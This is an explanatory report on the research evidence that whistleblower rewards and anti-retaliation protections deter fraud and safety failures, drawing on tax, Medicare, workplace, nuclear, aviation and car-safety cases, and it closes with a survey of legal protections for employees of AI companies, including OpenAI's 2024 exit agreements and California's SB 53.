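In *The deterrence effects of tax whistleblower laws*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) used data from 2005 to 2015 to compare companies exposed to the New York law with companies in neighbouring states. The affected companies' state tax rates rose by 7.1 per cent on average, and by 34.9 per cent among those that had avoided tax most aggressively, according to *Protecting Tax Whistleblowers Pays Off*, an article from Texas McCombs, the business school of one of the researchers, Aruhn Venkat.

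The article puts the gain to the state at $281 million a year, or 7.7 per cent of revenue, and the return on enforcement spending at over 3,000 per cent. Revenue would then be about $3.6 billion, so the article must mean revenue from company tax alone. At that rate of return, enforcement would cost about $9 million a year at most.

Several details suggest that fear of being reported by insiders was the cause. Tax avoidance fell more at companies that granted employees fewer stock options, where staff would lose less if a scandal lowered the share price. Companies also made less use of schemes such as routing profits through pairs of Irish companies. Tax avoidance fell when the law passed, and also when the state attorney general publicised cases against other companies. One of these was against Sprint, which settled for $330 million in 2018, of which the whistleblower received $63 million.

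Companies that could relocate most cheaply cut the number of their establishments in New York instead of reducing their tax avoidance, while those with the highest moving costs stayed and paid more tax. Venkat thinks the extra tax from companies that stayed probably makes up for the loss, but the $281 million does not account for the jobs that left with the establishments. Moves can also distort the estimate, because a company that closes an office in New York and opens one in New Jersey changes the comparison group too.

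The effective tax rate doesn't distinguish illegal evasion from legal avoidance, which a whistleblower cannot report as wrongdoing. Some companies may have given up lawful arrangements because they feared a lawsuit. A state treasury may welcome this, but it isn't the same as preventing fraud.

In Israel, a reporting scheme seems to have raised tax payments even though the tips brought in almost no revenue. In February 2013 the tax authority opened the Justice Hotline, which offered informants a percentage of the tax collected, according to Tel Aviv University. A large advertising campaign followed. Eli Amir, Adi Lazar and Shai Levi studied monthly income tax receipts from 2008 to 2016 in a 2018 article, which they summarise on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy.

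Tax receipts from companies rose after the hotline opened, and receipts from employees changed much less. Companies report their own profits, whereas employers deduct tax from wages before employees see the money, so employees can hide little. The researchers also used the tax authority's advice to divide 21 industries into those more and less prone to evasion, and found that receipts rose only in the more evasive ones.

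In October 2014 Israel's State Comptroller, who audits the government, reported that the tax authority lacked the staff to use the tips and had collected negligible sums from them. Tax receipts then fell, again mainly those from companies. The rise and fall together are stronger evidence of deterrence than either would be alone, because an unrelated cause would have had to appear and disappear at the right times.

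Companies have some choice about when they pay, however. A nervous company might have paid in 2013 what it would otherwise have paid in 2014. Receipts would then have risen and fallen even though the total barely changed. The episode is also relevant to the American programmes. If fear depends on what people believe about enforcement, news that the IRS has lost auditors could weaken deterrence long before award totals fall.

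### The leak from Liechtenstein

Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, copied customer files and later sold them to German intelligence for around €4.2 million. The public learned of the leak on 14 February 2008, when police raided the premises of Klaus Zumwinkel, the head of Deutsche Post. No leak had exposed customers of a tax haven bank before. Johannesen and Stolper (2017), in *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, used the surprise to study how other customers and banks reacted.

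Until 2008, deposits that foreign households and firms held in tax havens rose and fell with those in other international banking centres. In the first quarter of that year they fell by more than 10 per cent relative to the other centres. Banks' deposits with one another did not fall in the same way, which suggests that the early financial crisis was not the cause. The American cases against Swiss banks began in August, too late to explain the fall.

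Deposit figures are quarterly, so the study also used daily share prices. It covered the 46 listed Swiss banks that American prosecutors later investigated, or that later admitted helping Americans evade tax. Their shares fell by 2.2 per cent relative to the market over four days. The fall was 6.1 per cent for banks that prosecutors investigated and 1.2 per cent for those that came forward voluntarily. Shares in Swiss banks with no known link to tax evasion did not fall.

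Twelve later leaks, including the Panama Papers, had much weaker effects. Johannesen and Stolper (2021), the published version of the study, describes them as similar but smaller, while the Max Planck Society's *The deterrence effect of whistleblowing* (2022) reports that the later leaks did not significantly move share prices. The researchers think the first leak taught tax evaders to expect more leaks.

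The deposit figures don't show where the money went. Some owners may have declared it, and others may have moved it into shares or hidden it behind shell companies. The study also examines the effect of a government buying stolen data, which differs from a law that encourages employees to report. It mainly shows that people who break the law react quickly when insiders suddenly seem more dangerous.

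### What Medicare stopped paying

Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, estimated how much money False Claims Act suits saved Medicare after whistleblowers filed them. He measured specific deterrence, a fall in the kind of billing the whistleblower complained about, but not general deterrence, a fall in other kinds of fraud.

He grouped lawsuits with similar accusations and studied the four groups with the largest settlements that he could trace in Medicare's payment records. To estimate what Medicare would have spent without the suits, he used synthetic controls, a method related to difference-in-differences. He combined several kinds of spending, or several groups of hospitals, and weighted them so that the combination closely followed the suspect spending until the first suit. Fraudulent billing often grows unusually fast, so few other payments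 rose in the same way at the same time. He therefore shifted a comparison series forward or backward in time until its rise matched.

He estimated the savings as the gap between the blend and actual spending over the next five years. He discounted later savings by 10 per cent a year and subtracted any increase in spending on substitute treatments.

| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Spending deterred |
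|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated claims for unusually expensive patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| Maker promoted Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Hospitals kept spine patients overnight unnecessarily | $214 million | $281 million |
| Hospitals admitted patients who did not need a bed | $172 million | $1.2 billion |
| Total | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion |

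In the spine cases, a hospital received $6,000 to $11,000 for an overnight stay but at most $2,000 for outpatient treatment. After the suits, Medicare spent $539 million less on short stays and $258 million more on outpatient treatment. Leder-Luis found no evidence that the change harmed patients. The Botox suits had no deterrent effect. The regulator approved the drug for migraine about two months after the company settled claims that it had illegally promoted it for headaches, so the spending continued legally.

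The first row accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed sum for each diagnosis, plus "outlier" payments for patients who cost far more. Hospitals could get more outlier payments by manipulating their historical costs. These payments had reached about $500 million a month when a relator sued Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company, in November 2002. They then fell by more than half.

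Leder-Luis says the formula that hospitals exploited was the one that applied before 2004. If Medicare closed the loophole itself, some of the fall in spending would have happened without the suit, although the suit may have hastened the change. The other three cases deterred about $1.5 billion of spending, compared with settlements of just under $1 billion. That is still a good result, but excluding this case lowers the ratio of deterred spending to settlements from nearly 10 to 1.5.

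The headline estimate also depends on how fast the outlier payments would otherwise have grown. The blend of comparison payments implies that they would have kept rising steeply. When Leder-Luis instead assumed that suspect spending would have stayed flat in all four cases, the total fell to $5.56 billion. That assumption is conservative, since spending had been rising, and the total is still almost three times the settlements.

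He then compared the savings with the cost of litigation. In 2018 the Justice Department spent at most $99.1 million on health care suits by relators, the health department's lawyers $7.1 million and the courts about $2.3 million. The total of $108.5 million is a deliberate overestimate, because it includes work on other cases. He doesn't count relators' rewards as a cost to society, because they only transfer money from a company to a person.

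Private legal costs are harder to find. Leder-Luis uses the median cost of a malpractice suit, $122,140, to estimate that the 446 health care suits filed in 2018 cost about $109 million, or twice the median per case. He supposes that each side spent double the median, which would bring the total nearer $218 million, but this would not change his conclusion.

He says that these four groups of cases alone more than paid for the public costs of the whole programme since 1986. At the 2018 rate, those costs total roughly $3.5 billion, which the savings from deterrence exceed only if the outlier case is included. The case for the programme doesn't depend on his claim, however, because settlements in all health care suits by relators had reached $26.5 billion, more than seven times the public cost. The government would have recovered some of that anyway.

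Leder-Luis took the four cases from the minority of suits that succeeded. Only 36 per cent of the health care suits in his data recovered any money, and an unsuccessful suit still costs both sides. He also takes the existence of the Act as given, so his results show what particular suits achieved, not how much fraud there would be if nobody could sue.

Under the Act, a relator's share depends on money the government has already lost, but much of the public benefit comes from preventing future losses. Suppose a clinic began overbilling Medicare by $200,000 a year and an employee noticed after one year. Triple damages would be $600,000, and a 20 per cent share would be $120,000. With a 36 per cent chance of success, the expected payment is about $43,000, far less than a lawsuit costs. A lawyer would probably not take the case, even though the fraud might continue for decades.

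### Less fraud or better-hidden fraud?

These researchers all had to measure wrongdoing indirectly, and the accounting studies use a rather distant proxy. The F-score comes from a model fitted to detected frauds, so it may reflect the chance of being caught as well as the chance of cheating.

Heemin Lee argues that if whistleblowers raise the detection rate, a fall in the number of frauds found means an even larger fall in the number committed. For example, if frauds found fall from 20 to 18 while the detection rate rises from 20 to 25 per cent, frauds committed fall from 100 to 72.

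The argument fails if companies hide things better. If detection dropped from 20 to 15 per cent, 18 found frauds would mean that companies had committed 120, more than before. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model by Zheng in which rewards that are too high can lead companies to withhold the information employees need to report a problem, making whistleblowing less likely. Ruth could not have reported the false certificates if her company had let only two trusted managers see them.

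Nobody has shown that large numbers of companies respond to the threat of being reported by hiding wrongdoing better. Secrecy also hampers a company's own work, because engineers who can't see test results can't fix faults. Better concealment is a less likely explanation for the results of the tax and Medicare studies than for those of the accounting studies. Companies in New York and Israel paid more tax, whereas hiding profits better would have reduced what they paid.

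Other reforms made around the same time are a more serious problem. Dodd-Frank changed much of financial regulation at once, and governments began several campaigns against tax havens within about a year of the Liechtenstein leak. Comparison groups control for reforms that affect everyone equally, but not for those that affect one group more. In the Medicare study, the reform that could confound the results concerns the payments that produce most of the savings. States that pass whistleblower laws may also be getting tougher on fraud in other ways. Heemin Lee checked for this by leaving out companies whose home state had passed such a law, and the effect remained.

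Publication bias may make deterrence look stronger than it is. Journals prefer studies that find an effect, and a researcher who finds no deterrence may never submit the result. All the published studies here found at least some deterrence. Results can also change substantially between drafts. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, an early account of Heemin Lee's work, reported that the state laws and the SEC programme each reduced the probability of fraud by about 7 per cent, and that audit fees fell by 5 per cent after companies became subject to the state laws. In Lee's later work with Berger, the estimated reductions in fraud are 11.5 per cent for the state laws and 12 to 22 per cent for the SEC programme, and the SEC programme had no detectable effect on audit fees. Papers normally change during review, but these differences suggest that the true uncertainty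 is wider than the published range.

The evidence that the threat of being reported deters wrongdoing is stronger than the evidence on how much it deters. Researchers found signs of deterrence in American company accounts, tax payments in New York and Israel, deposits in tax havens and Medicare bills. If the threat deterred nobody, several different errors would have had to produce these results.

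### Money, exposure and protection

Nearly all of these studies test the effect of a reward or an actual exposure. New York, Israel, Dodd-Frank and the False Claims Act all offer money. The American laws also ban retaliation, so a study of the whole package can't separate the ban's effect from the reward's. Berger and Lee's design comes close to isolating the effect of the money, because Sarbanes-Oxley already protected employees of both groups of companies before 2011. Heemin Lee left Sarbanes-Oxley out of her study because it pays no reward.

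The closest thing to a test of protection is Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017). According to Constantine Cannon's *New Study Finds That Whistleblowers Deter Corporate Malfeasance*, Wilde obtained government records of employees' retaliation cases from 2003 to 2010, before Dodd-Frank's rewards began. For at least two years after facing whistleblowers' allegations, companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than comparable companies.

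Employees rarely won such cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, so an accusation may change a company's behaviour even when the employee gets nothing. But companies may attract accusations when their behaviour is at its worst, and might have improved anyway. Wilde's result also concerns companies that an employee had already accused, so it cannot show whether the law made other companies more careful, which a legislator offering protection without payment would need to know.

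| Study and what it tests | Affected group | Comparison group | Outcome and estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and Lee: reward | Companies first exposed to paid informants in 2011 | Companies already exposed through state pension funds | Probability of accounting fraud, down 12–22% | Managers may not have known about the earlier exposure |
| Wiedman and Zhu: reward | US companies after the SEC programme began | Earlier years, allowing for other regulation | Likelihood of reporting fraud, significantly down | Hard to separate from other changes after the financial crisis |
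| Lee, Ng and colleagues: reward | Companies exposed to New York's 2010 law | Companies in neighbouring states | State tax rate, up 7.1% | Some companies left; measure includes legal avoidance |
| Amir, Lazar and Levi: reward and publicity | Israeli companies and evasion-prone industries | Employees and other industries | Tax receipts, up and then down | Companies may only have changed when they paid |
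| Johannesen and Stolper: exposure | Tax havens and the banks linked to evasion | Other banking centres and banks | Deposits, down more than 10%; share prices, down 2.2% | One surprise, early in the financial crisis |
| Leder-Luis: reward and lawsuit | Medicare billing that relators challenged | Weighted blend of other billing or hospitals | $18.9 billion deterred, against $1.9 billion in settlements | One case supplies most of the total |
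| Wilde: exposure, without a securities reward | Companies that employees had accused | Similar companies | Misreporting and tax aggressiveness, down for two years or more | Accused companies might have improved anyway |

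## Does it work for safety failures as well as for fraud?

Protecting workers from retaliation seems to make workplaces safer, even without rewards for reporting. After courts in most American states began protecting workers who reported wrongdoing or claimed compensation for injuries, serious accidents fell by roughly a tenth. Research on fraud has no comparable result because nearly all of it covers cases where the whistleblower could also earn a reward.

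### When nobody has stolen anything

A dangerous machine may cause no financial loss until it kills someone, so Ruth could expect no reward for reporting valves that were honestly certified but badly designed.

Ruth may also be unable to prove that she is right. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a valve will burst and kill a sailor within ten years, while an equally experienced colleague puts the chance at 0.1 per cent. Neither is lying, and even if Ruth's estimate is correct, there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody dies and she appears to have raised a false alarm. A false test certificate is easier to prove, because an investigator can find out whether anyone ran the test.

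A law that protected only reports that proved true would therefore be especially harsh on people who report dangers, because someone like Ruth could know everything about the valves' design and still not know whether one would burst.

Safety is easier to study than fraud in one respect, because a death at work usually enters the official record whether or not anyone complained beforehand. A fall in deaths is therefore much better evidence that work has become safer than a fall in detected frauds is that fraud has become rarer.

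### When courts protected workers

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. In 1973 a court in Indiana made an exception for Dorothy Frampton, whose employer had dismissed her for claiming workers' compensation, the insurance that pays people injured at work. In 1981 a court in Illinois did the same for Ray Palmateer, who had given the police information about a fellow employee. Lawyers call this the public policy exception. Only California had a version of it in 1970, but 15 states had one by 1980 and 42 by 1990.

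*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) uses a difference-in-differences comparison of states that adopted an exception at different dates. A judge can create an exception only when a suitable case comes to court, and earlier research found that neither politics nor the economy predicted when a state would adopt one. The timing was therefore close to accidental, which makes the comparison more trustworthy than most.

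The researchers measured danger in two ways. They counted the inspections that OSHA, the American safety regulator, made from 1979 to 2005 after accidents that killed a worker or put three or more in hospital. Employers must report these accidents, and OSHA must then inspect. The researchers also typed in old records of deaths at work from 1970 to 2000. The table shows the change after each kind of protection began, in the simplest version of their model.

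| Protection | Serious accidents | Deaths at work |
|---|---|---|
| Court rulings (public policy exception) | −12.8% | −12.5% |
| State whistleblower statutes | −8.3% | −2.9%, could be chance |
| State statutes protecting compensation claims | −3.1%, could be chance | −3.9%, could be chance |

In a state with a million workers and an average accident rate, a 12.8 per cent fall would cut serious accidents from about 31 a year to 27. Accidents had not been falling unusually fast before the rulings, but they dropped clearly in the following year and stayed lower for at least five years.

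The estimate for the court rulings held up well. It ranged from about 9 to 13 per cent with different controls, although it was only weakly significant with the most controls. The rulings had no effect on inspections that OSHA had scheduled for other reasons or on deaths outside work, so a general change in inspections or accidents is unlikely to explain the result. A test that assigned the rulings to random states 10,000 times gave a similar level of significance.

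Between 1980 and 1994 the rate of deaths at work fell by 41 per cent, while the share of employment in states with the exception rose by 45 percentage points. A 12.4 per cent reduction for 45 per cent of workers lowers the national rate by 5.6 per cent, which is about 14 per cent of the total fall. The published version, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), reports the same share.

This is the most direct test of protection without reward, because the rulings offered no payment for information. A worker could win punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer and can be large, but only if the employer had retaliated against her. In the study of unemployment benefits, the benefits also reduced what workers lost by being dismissed, but the law on retaliation did not change.

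However, the exception protects both whistleblowers and workers who claim compensation for injuries, and the study cannot fully separate the two effects. Fifteen states had adopted it by 1980, before the first ruling on whistleblowing, so some of the early improvement must have come from other protected acts. Employers pay higher insurance premiums when injured workers claim, which gives them a reason to prevent injuries even if nobody reports a hazard. The whistleblower statutes are a better test of reporting alone, but their estimated effect is smaller and less stable.

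The statutes may have worked less well because employers had less to lose under them. Only Montana and New Jersey let whistleblowers claim punitive damages under their statutes, and about half of the states with such statutes offered no more than reinstatement and back pay. Johnson and colleagues found that statutes with punitive damages reduced injuries more than those without.

Federal law had offered only very weak protection since 1970. Under section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a worker has 30 days to complain and the employer faces no fine. In a 1990 survey, fewer than one in ten OSHA inspectors said workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation. The advocacy group Public Citizen argues that newer laws mostly protect people who report fraud or defective products, and leave workers who report dangers to themselves with only section 11(c).

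Unions seem to have made the court rulings more effective. Serious accidents fell by 20 per cent in workplaces with a union, and in the fullest version of the model they barely changed in workplaces without one. Unions explain the law to workers and help them use it. Far fewer American workers have a union now than in the 1980s, so the same rulings might achieve less today.

The researchers also looked for signs that employers had become more careful. In one version of their model, the combined severity of safety violations found in OSHA's scheduled inspections outside construction fell by 13.5 per cent after the rulings. In the simplest version it fell by only about 4 per cent, which could be chance, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Bozos and colleagues' *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* examined state laws against lawsuits that companies bring to silence critics. Injury rates fell at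 workplaces in states that passed such a law, compared with the same company's workplaces elsewhere. This too suggests that people prevent accidents by speaking up, and do so more when it is safer.

### Nuclear power: counting complaints to find fear

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, accepts any claim that something in the activities it regulates is improper or inadequate, even if the worker cannot show that anyone broke a rule. Its own staff then investigate whether the claim is true. If two workers disagreed about a reactor valve, for example, independent NRC engineers could examine it.

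The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, most of them containing one to three separate concerns, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. Over five years its staff confirmed about 22 per cent of concerns about reactors and 47 per cent of those about other users of nuclear material. Some of the rest were too vague to check, so an unconfirmed concern was not necessarily wrong.

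The NRC also uses the number of allegations as a warning sign. Workers who trust their managers will usually tell them first, so a burst of reports to the regulator may mean that people at a plant are afraid to raise concerns internally. Workers at the typical operating site made three allegations in 2024. Those at Saint Lucie in Florida made 20, up from 4 the year before. The NRC interviewed about 75 people in the plant's operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command.

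A high number of allegations does not always mean that workers are afraid to raise concerns. Quad Cities in Illinois went from 3 allegations to 11, but inspectors spoke to 179 people there and found that workers felt free to raise concerns. Counts also rise with the amount of work on a site. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia drew 38 allegations in 2021, during construction, and 4 in 2024.

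A separate law, section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, bans retaliation against nuclear workers, and the NRC's record on retaliation is less impressive. Retaliation was the most common subject of allegations in 2024, but only 41 per cent of the claims about reactors met the basic conditions for an investigation. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had upheld none of the 2024 claims, although most of those that met the conditions were still open. In 83 per cent of the closed cases that had met the conditions, the worker withdrew after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation.

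At Saint Lucie the NRC confirmed through 75 interviews that operators were afraid to speak up, yet it upheld none of the retaliation claims from the plant. A retaliation claim requires proof that a manager punished a particular person for a particular report. A regulator that relied only on such claims would have missed the operators' fear.

The process covers every American reactor, so there is no comparison group, and nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented.

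### Aviation: forgiving mistakes

American aviation has a whistleblower statute, but it also has a system for people to report their own mistakes. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send an account of an unsafe event to NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA removes the names and passes on the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine people or suspend their licences, does not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. Someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the breach in another way.

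Suppose a mechanic forgets to refit a cover and notices a day later. The whistleblower statute is of little use to him because he would be reporting himself, and neither a ban on retaliation nor a reward would lead him to come forward. The promise not to punish gives him a reason to describe what happened, and other airlines can then learn that the cover is easy to forget.

Now suppose his manager orders him to leave the cover off to save time. An anonymous account can warn others about the practice, but it cannot support a case against the manager, because NASA has removed the identifying details. The mechanic needs the whistleblower statute, AIR-21, which bans retaliation against employees who report actual or alleged breaches of aviation safety rules. If he loses his job, he has 90 days to complain to OSHA, and the law offers no reward.

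The two schemes complement each other, but reports to NASA are voluntary, so their number cannot show how often things go wrong or whether flying has become safer as a result.

### Cars: a reward for reporting a defect

Congress created a reward programme for car safety in 2015. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can pay an employee or contractor of a carmaker, parts supplier or dealer who reports a defect likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury, even if the defect breaches no standard. The whistleblower can be paid only if the government wins penalties of more than $1 million, and can then receive 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects.

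The programme's best-known case concerned the Theta II engine, which Hyundai and Kia used in many models. Parts inside it could break, stopping the car and in severe cases causing a fire. NHTSA's *Whistleblower Award Determination* gives the history. A Hyundai employee in South Korea raised the problem inside the company, was rebuffed, and took documents to NHTSA in August 2016. The agency opened two investigations in May 2017. The two companies settled in November 2020, and the whistleblower received $24.3 million a year later.

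That was the maximum 30 per cent, but only of the $81 million that the companies had paid, out of $210 million in agreed penalties. The rest was money that they could spend on safety improvements or would owe only if they broke the agreement. The whistleblower asked for $41.1 million, to include the safety spending, but NHTSA refused because the government had not collected that money. A settlement that replaces fines with safety spending therefore reduces the reward.

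NHTSA penalised Hyundai and Kia for allegedly recalling the cars too late and giving it inaccurate information, not for building a weak engine. Carmakers must report safety defects and recall the affected vehicles promptly, so hiding a danger breaks the law even if the design was legal. If Hyundai had listened to its employee and recalled every affected car at once, more drivers would have been safe sooner, but there would have been no penalty and no whistleblower reward.

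The case shows that a reward can help to expose a danger, but it is almost the only evidence the programme has produced. NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* page still listed only one award in March 2026. NHTSA did not complete its detailed rules until December 2024, nine years after Congress acted, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). Until then, lawyers had little guidance for advising engineers, which may have discouraged reports. Few cases may also end in penalties large enough for an award.

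### Boeing: reports that did not fix the problem

John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years and was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory that builds the 787. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Family of Boeing whistleblower settles lawsuit with aircraft maker over his death*, he told his supervisors about safety problems before he retired in 2017 and told journalists afterwards. He said he had seen metal shavings that could have cut the nearby flight control wiring, and that up to a quarter of the 787's oxygen systems had problems. He also claimed that Boeing had retaliated against him.

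Barnett reported his concerns, and in 2017 the FAA upheld a related complaint of his, finding that the factory had lost track of at least 53 faulty parts. His claim that Boeing retaliated remains an allegation. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing to Pay $50,000 Over Suicide of Quality Inspector* (2025) reports that he was still giving evidence in that case when he died in March 2024, and that the authorities ruled his death a suicide.

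His family sued Boeing over his death, and the company agreed to pay at least $50,000. Insurance Journal's *Boeing to Pay $50,000 Over Suicide of Quality Inspector* (2025) reports that $20,000 of this was for legal costs, and that a separate confidential settlement would end his other claims, including the retaliation case. That would leave no court ruling on whether Boeing punished him. AVweb's *Boeing Reaches $50K Deal in Whistleblower Case* reports that Boeing denies contributing to his death and says it had already reviewed the issues he raised.

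Acting on Barnett's warnings alone could not have prevented the January 2024 accident in which a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max in flight, although many people connected the two. That aircraft was a different model, built at a different factory, from the one he had reported on. At most, his warnings and the accident together suggest a wider weakness in Boeing's quality control.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, told a House committee in December 2019 that he had urged the head of the programme to halt production in June 2018 because exhausted staff were making mistakes. Production continued, and two 737 Max aircraft crashed within the next nine months, killing 346 people. Investigators mainly blamed flight-control software that could act on a single faulty sensor, which was not what Pierson had warned about. He believes that conditions in the factory contributed,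 but nobody has proved it.

Both men told managers who had the power to act. A ban on retaliation could have protected their jobs, but it would not have made anyone inspect a wire or stop a production line. The NRC's process goes further because it obliges officials outside the company to look into the concern.

*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) uses a mathematical model of hospitals in Britain's National Health Service to suggest another reason why reports fail. When a problem is hard for outsiders to verify, a whistleblower needs colleagues to back her up, but they may have taken part in the bad practice themselves. If eight of ten nurses on a ward have signed for checks they skipped, confirming the report would expose all eight. In the model, once enough colleagues are implicated, none of them supports the whistleblower, and protecting her job does not change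 their decision.

The model contains no data, and it assumes that protection affects only the first person to speak. In practice, a colleague who confirms a report may also qualify for protection, although retaliation law would not necessarily save her from discipline for her own part in the failure. Aviation's promise not to punish honest mistakes is meant to address the fear of such discipline, but it would not cover the nurses, who skipped the checks deliberately.

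### A breach or a danger?

These schemes differ in whether someone must have broken a rule before a worker can use them.

| Scheme | What a worker can report | Must there be a breach? | What the worker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c), workplace safety | Hazards at work | No | A weak ban on retaliation |
| NRC allegation process | Anything improper or inadequate in regulated nuclear work | No | An examination by the regulator |
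| Nuclear ban on retaliation | Alleged breaches of nuclear safety law | An alleged one | Remedies for retaliation |
| NASA incident reports | Unsafe events, including the worker's own mistakes | No | Usually no penalty for an honest mistake |
| AIR-21, aviation | Alleged breaches of aviation safety rules | An alleged one | Remedies for retaliation |
| Car safety ban on retaliation | Defects and breaches | No, for a defect | Remedies for retaliation |
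| Car safety reward | Defects and breaches likely to cause death or serious injury | Yes, with penalties above $1 million | 10–30% of the penalties collected |

Where the law requires only an alleged breach, a worker who reasonably believes there was one can be protected even if she is mistaken. But she still has to connect her fear to a rule, which is difficult when the danger is new and nobody has written one. Laws that cover hazards or defects require less. OSHA's *Know Your Rights* gives the example of a worker who called the agency about what she believed was a fire hazard that her employer had refused to fix. Under such a law, Ruth and her more optimistic colleague could both be reasonable, and his disagreement would not remove her protection.

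Payment is different, because an agency can share a penalty only after somebody has broken a rule. American car law addresses this by making it illegal to conceal a danger, but that works only if the company knew about the danger. If two competent engineers disagree about whether a part is safe, the company can believe the one who thinks it is and honestly say that it knew of no defect. Then there may be no penalty to share, even if the part later fails.

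## What protection do employees of AI companies have now?

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to the AI industry. In late 2026, an employee who is worried about a model has to rely on a California statute that covers certain safety staff, some general state laws, European law if she works in Europe, and a securities rule that most engineers probably don't know about. Several of these protections are new, and a 2024 dispute over exit paperwork contributed a lot to the push for them.

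### The price of leaving OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the spring of 2024. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put at nearly $2 million.

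Kokotajlo stood to lose more than sixty times the $30,000 that Ruth, the valve engineer, first expected a report to cost her. The company could impose that loss by enforcing a contract, without dismissing anyone or inventing a reason.

After the news site Vox published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had not known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but such a threat can deter people from speaking out even if the company never carries it out.

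A ban on retaliation would have done little for Kokotajlo. He had resigned, he wanted to speak to the public rather than a regulator, and the risks that worried him did not involve lawbreaking. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws covered only illegal conduct.

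The signatories asked companies to promise voluntarily to stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish someone who goes public after those routes have failed. The law now requires some of these measures for some employees, but no American statute discussed here protects an AI employee who goes straight to a newspaper.

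### A securities rule about contracts

Rule 21F-17, a federal rule that the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, already applied to OpenAI's paperwork. It prohibits anyone from impeding a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The SEC need not show that the contract silenced anybody. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could be dismissed for discussing the matter without permission. The SEC knew of nobody the form had silenced. In 2023 the hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, partly because it had withheld departing employees' deferred pay until they confirmed that they had filed no complaint with any agency. This resembles OpenAI's use of equity quite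 closely.

In July 2024 lawyers for unnamed whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to seek the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, also wrote to Altman about the allegedly illegal agreements, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

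The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones, because a private company can also mislead the people who buy its shares. Its weakness is that it covers only securities violations. An employee who thinks her company has lied to investors about safety tests can go to the SEC whatever she has signed, and might earn a reward. If the model is dangerous but the company has told investors the truth, the rule does not help her. It also leaves enforcement to the SEC, so an employee whose contract breaks the rule can report the contract but cannot count on winning damages.

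### California: a strong right for a small group

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, was the first American statute with protections written for employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a handful have done.

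An employee covered by SB 53 may report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken SB 53. She needs reasonable cause to believe this, but not proof. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish her for reporting or use a contract or policy to prevent her from doing so.

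A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this threshold is too high, and for reports of danger they are right, because a model that seemed likely to push a few vulnerable users towards suicide would not meet it.

The second subject is broader than it looks, however, because SB 53 requires the larger developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Suppose Ruth changes industry and tests AI models in San Francisco, and she finds that her company released a model without a test it had promised in its framework. She can report a breach of SB 53 without showing that anyone might die. If the company had never promised the test, she would have to argue that the release risked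 a catastrophe. A written promise made the same difference for the defence contractors who misreported their cybersecurity scores.

Larger developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and at least once a quarter they must pass reports and responses to their officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. This only partly meets one of the requests in the 2024 letter, because the company runs the channel itself. If the person works on a small team, the company may be able to work out who they are.

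An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for an agency to act. The burden of proof is the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley, which favours employees. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay her legal fees if she wins. The Act does not offer double back pay or a reward.

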